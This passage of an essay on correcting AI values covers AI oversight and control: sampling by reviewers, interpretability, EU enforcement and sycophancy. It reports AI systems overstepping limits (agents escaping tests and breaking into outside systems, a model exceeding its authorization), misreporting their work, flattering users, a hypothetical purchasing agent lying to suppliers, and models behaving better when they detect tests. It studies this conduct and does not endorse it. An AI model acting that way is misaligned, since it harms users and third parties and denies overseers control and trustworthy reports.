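Most of OpenAI's changes after these incidents restricted what its models could do. Models now train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. In the drift model, these restrictions leave x unchanged but reduce the harm a system can do at that distance. OpenAI adopted them because, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges, it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. Containment also loosens once employees and customers use a model for practical work, because the model needs access to their files, tools and networks. Safety then depends more on the model's values and on monitoring.

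The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a correction of values, because OpenAI gave up a release over how the model behaved towards its users. It held the model back in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. The public can't tell from the new release whether OpenAI found the cause. Like the purchasing agent, GPT-6.1 might have misread its limits or cared too little about them, and more training examples might fix the first problem while only hiding the second.

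In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September, OpenAI also proposes a stricter standard for continuing to train. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The proposal would move some of the burden of proof to developers, since overseers would no longer have to find a fault to justify stopping. This helps most with faults that overseers are bad at noticing.

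### Whether people can stay in the loop

Steven Byrnes doubts that present practice is a good guide to how closely people will supervise later systems. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he distinguishes testing a system before release from supervising it while it runs. He supports testing but doesn't expect it to give much confidence. He points out that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and is still radically uncertain about humanity's future. He argues that an AI chief executive would be useful only if it kept working out new things in new fields, and testers couldn't predict what those would be.

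Byrnes takes live supervision more seriously, but he doubts it will last once AI no longer needs people to select ideas and build on them. He also thinks many plans to have AI do alignment research get the order wrong. An AI tool might make researchers 50% more productive without raising the problem, but a system that made them ten times as productive, or replaced them, would already be the kind of autonomous learner they were hoping to learn how to align.

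A reviewer who spends one minute on each decision can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If a system makes 48,000 decisions a day, she sees 1% of them. If she corrected every fault in those decisions and none elsewhere, k would be 0.01, and the system would settle at a distance of 1.0 under the push in the table.

But she doesn't have to see every instance of a bad habit to discover it. If a habit affects one decision in 1,000 and she checks 480 random decisions a day, she has a 38% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 91% chance of seeing it within five days. The developers can then retrain the model against the habit, including in cases she never saw. Sampling can therefore keep up with a fast system if its faults recur and she recognizes them.

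Sampling is much weaker against a single disastrous act, which may not recur. It is also weaker against a system that behaves better when it can tell it is being checked. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees early signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he nevertheless offers what is probably the best reply to doubts like Byrnes's. He expects judging models by their behaviour to get harder as they improve, but he sees no equally basic reason why examining what happens inside them must get harder too. A more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test, but it is not clearly better at doing so without thinking about it.

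If that is right, people could supervise a system without following all of its work. Hubinger proposes using interpretability tools during training and practising on "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned. Because researchers know what is wrong with these models, they can measure what share of the faults their tools detect. OpenAI's classifiers, which read internal activity at every token, are an early use of the same idea. As with any proxy, though, training a model against the detector may only teach it to evade detection.

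Hubinger would also like AI to do most of the alignment research eventually, but he thinks people still need to work on it themselves. Developers would have to align the AI researcher first, and they couldn't judge its progress on problems they had not studied. The AI researcher might also need more time than companies racing each other would give it.

Another option is to limit how far systems get ahead of their overseers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. InfoCom reports that they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Such limits would control the gap that Engels and colleagues varied in their games, but only if developers could measure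 it. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step.

Byrnes mentions an option for anyone who concludes that people can't keep overseeing AI. Developers could give AI social and moral drives that people are happy with, then accept whatever it comes to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. He calls this a cop-out and doesn't think today's training methods would produce such a system by default. Developers would also give up the chance to correct the AI's values later, so they would have to get the drives right at the start.

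Human oversight of AI continues only while people choose to maintain it, whereas reality corrects false beliefs regardless of what anyone wants. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The company also says that its last pause made it lose ground to competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

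## Law and markets as a continuing correction of AI values

A law can bind all AI developers at once, and customers can leave any company whose product they dislike. Both pressures last as long as a system is in use, so they might keep correcting its values after its developer would have stopped. But courts and customers act on the company, which then has to change the model.

### From a fine to a model's values

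Suppose the purchasing agent from the previous section starts telling suppliers that a rival has quoted a lower price when none has. The company saves money, so it has no reason to look into it. Eventually a supplier may talk to the rival and complain to a regulator, which may investigate and fine the company. The agent loses nothing. It will change only if someone retrains it, and the fine contains no information about which training would work. Instead of retraining the agent, the developer could block some of its messages, write contracts that shift the risk to customers, or stop selling it in that country.

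Fines also have to be large and likely enough to matter. If a breach earns a company G and the company has a probability q of paying a fine F, then a company that cares only about money gains from the breach whenever G is greater than qF. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) risk fines of up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company sees a 5% chance of paying that, any breach worth more than €30 million is profitable. The formula understates the effect of fines on most companies, because managers also fear bad publicity and many want to obey the law anyway.

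### The first months of European enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. These duties concern a company's procedures, so a developer that never tested for whether its model liked making users dependent on it could probably perform all of them and still release a model that did.

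In late August the European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

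The first serious test of the law concerns two incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Separately, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October and planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies replied on 24 November and that the Commission had not yet imposed a penalty.

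Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, officials were still reading the companies' answers. OpenAI's own monitors flagged the September incident within 15 minutes. Investigators need time to be fair, but a developer may replace the model under investigation before they reach a decision.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts some research done before a release. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters for the argument about values because models acquire them in training. A law that applied only to products on sale would take effect after those values had formed, and it would not cover damage a system did in the laboratory.

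Other rules forbid a particular result. Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Breaches can bring fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Courts can enforce such a rule more easily because an image is easier to judge than a motive. But a developer can also comply by filtering out the images, which restricts what the system does without changing its values.

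The duty to report may do more to correct a model's values than the threat of a fine. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that companies must tell the EU about incidents immediately. Outsiders who learn of a fault can press the company for a repair it might have delayed, and if the report becomes public, other developers can test their own models for the same fault.

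### Agents that want to obey the law

Fines would matter less if agents were already motivated to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing them that way. It focuses on agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and so could commit the crimes that people commit with computers. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), adds that such agents should obey the law even when instructed not to, and that governments should verify this before giving them official power. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), the central legal idea is that an agent could have legal duties, and be held responsible for breaking them, without gaining the full rights of a person.

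The proposal would give an agent a reason to care about an outside signal. Ruth changed her bets when she learned what her grandson enjoyed, because she wanted him to have fun. Similarly, an agent that wanted to obey whatever the law currently required would change its conduct when a parliament changed the law, without any retraining. Learning more about the law would correct its conduct, much as watching tosses corrects a forecast.

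Trainers would still have to instil this desire and make it outweigh the agent's other aims. Bushnaq gave the same answer to the similar idea of a model that wants the values its trainers intended. An agent that only wanted to avoid punishment would behave the same as one with this desire wherever it expected an inspection.

Even a sincere desire to obey the law would not fully correct an agent's values. Statutes are often vague, and courts can take years to settle what they mean, so the agent would depend heavily on its own legal judgement, a skill that gets poor feedback. Much harmful conduct is legal, including most flattery. An agent that cared only about compliance might find it easier to persuade people to change a law than to give up a plan the law forbade. It would also obey cruel laws, which human officials sometimes refuse to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only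 a first step that leaves many important questions open.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Customers can act much faster than courts. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version flattered people so much that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. After widespread complaints, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

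OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what caused the flattery. The company trains its models with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it followed the users' response and released the update.

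Users therefore pushed the model toward agreeing with them through their ratings and away from it through their complaints. A thumbs-up records how one person felt about one answer, and Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like agreement. The complaints were about what sort of adviser the model had become, and were probably closer to what users wanted on reflection. But they came only after the update had reached a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

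The correction took less than a week, partly because the flattery was crude and partly because OpenAI had an earlier version to return to. A model that flattered more subtly could win the same approval without provoking complaints. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The company has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over such faults even when user trials go well.

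### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Thumbs-up ratings were only one part of GPT-4o's training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models entirely on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini from short biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version.

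They tested each trained model against its original on 1,024 new cases and had GPT-4o check the texts for harmful content. The second method gave these results:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
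| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

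The paper's abstract makes these effects look larger and neater than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in deception from the other. The trained Llama model made false claims in 2.6% of its pitches, so even if each one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain less than half of its six-point gain in sales. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, the audience was mostly rewarding something else, perhaps a livelier style, and the extra false claims were a by-product.

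El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. False product claims and populism also rose in this version. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated customers could not examine the products, but El and Zou point out that real users can draw on other knowledge and penalize invented claims. A buyer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, but a voter may never learn that a campaign statement was false. False product claims may also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the American law that prohibits deceptive trade practices. A company's own rules can also help. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on the election material through its service, but El and Zou found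 no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

### Whether competition favours systems that gain resources

Competition could also change the mix of AI systems in use, even if no one trains a model on its sales. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that selection acts wherever competing systems differ, and that a species that looks after itself usually does better than one that makes sacrifices for other species. He concludes that the most successful AI agents would probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

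*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even if the AI has no selfish motive. An AI counts as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control. Systems that gain money, computing power or users would spread for the same reason, whatever they wanted them for.

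A small advantage can add up quickly. Suppose that 1% of sellers use the trained Llama model and the rest use the original, and that each season the ratio between the two groups grows by the trained model's winning margin, 520/405, or about 1.28. After 19 seasons, most sellers would use the trained model, and its higher rate of false claims would have spread with it. If regulators shut down more than about 22% of its users each season, the trained model would lose ground. In the drift model, competition like this pushes steadily on every company's systems at once. If Hendrycks is right, the argument about values understates the problem, because its claim is only that nothing strong draws values towards the intended ones.

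One reply is that people still do most of the selecting. They bred dogs from wolves by favouring animals that were easy to live with, and they could favour trustworthy AI in the same way. Developers can also copy what makes a rival's product useful without copying its faults. This reply is good for traits that customers can see and care about, but weaker for hidden traits and for harm to someone other than the customer. The purchasing agent's lies, for example, harm suppliers and save its owner money. The reply also assumes that people will keep doing the selecting.

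Hendrycks's argument also depends on new models inheriting traits from earlier ones in some way. If each new model started afresh, the previous model's success would have little effect on the new one's character.

### How behaviour passes to later models

Developers replace their models often and treat their written specifications as provisional. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organization Forethought, cites OpenAI's statement that its Model Spec is meant to apply zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic's that its constitution for Claude will probably change in important ways. Forethought nevertheless expects the standards developers set for today's models to have a large influence on much more capable ones.

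Part of the reason is that developers train new models on text written by older ones. Experiments suggest that a model can pick up another model's intentions from such text even after researchers remove every example of the other model acting on them. Forethought thinks developers can easily train away a narrow, visible habit but may struggle to change broad attitudes quickly.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep a specification. Rewriting one means getting many teams to agree again, and billions of conversations have already exposed the faults of the old one. Users get attached to a model's manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to drop GPT-4o. Other companies' software may depend on a model refusing harmful requests.

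Public expectations can also keep a standard in place. If everyone knows that chatbots do not favour their maker or the government of the day, the public would see a company change this, and customers or voters could punish it. This comes closest to the way the world corrects beliefs, because outsiders keep comparing the model with a standard it did not set. Forethought is uncertain how strong this effect will be. The GPT-4o update shows one of its limits, since the published standard did not prevent the flattery, although it gave critics something to hold OpenAI to.

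The other mechanisms preserve whatever is already there, including mistakes. Forethought worries that rules written for a chatbot could end up governing a far more capable system. If AI research sped up until models improved every week, supervisors under pressure would probably give each new model its predecessor's specification by default. Forethought recommends preparing alternative specifications, training data and tests in advance, and taking particular care when AI starts a new kind of work, before habits settle. For instance, models don't treat people other than their own users in a consistent way. Claude, running a vending machine, might give a customer far too generous a deal or drive an extremely hard bargain.

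### Institutions that no longer need people

Law and markets can correct AI on people's behalf only while they still respond to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that they respond because they depend on human work. People influence governments and the economy deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because both need them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

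If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of that influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Suppose workers earn 60 of the 100 units an economy produces each year, and AI then raises output to 1,000 units. If workers' share falls to 10%, they earn 100 units, so they are richer than before but direct a far smaller share of the economy. If it falls to 2%, they earn 20 and are poorer as well. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment. They call the second absolute disempowerment if it leaves people struggling to meet basic needs.

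The main present-day example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. People there tend to take less part in politics, and the government can keep the loyalty of the elite and the army by sharing out money. AI could have a similar effect on a government that taxed AI companies' profits and automated its police. AI might also draft and interpret laws, and an AI agent that obeyed the law would then be following rules that other AI systems had helped to write.

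One objection is that institutions restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Protecting people from one institution can also make them dependent on another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but the government would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

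But rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Most pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet they vote, and politicians seek their support. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens. These cases suggest that people could keep their influence if they had secure rights and a share in the ownership of AI before they lost their economic importance. The evidence is limited, because pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still depend on human work.

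*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, since people who were losing their incomes might use their remaining votes to slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard, because companies and countries that held back would fall behind those that did not. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of power. Their proposals include measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so that people can see their influence shrinking while they still have enough to respond.
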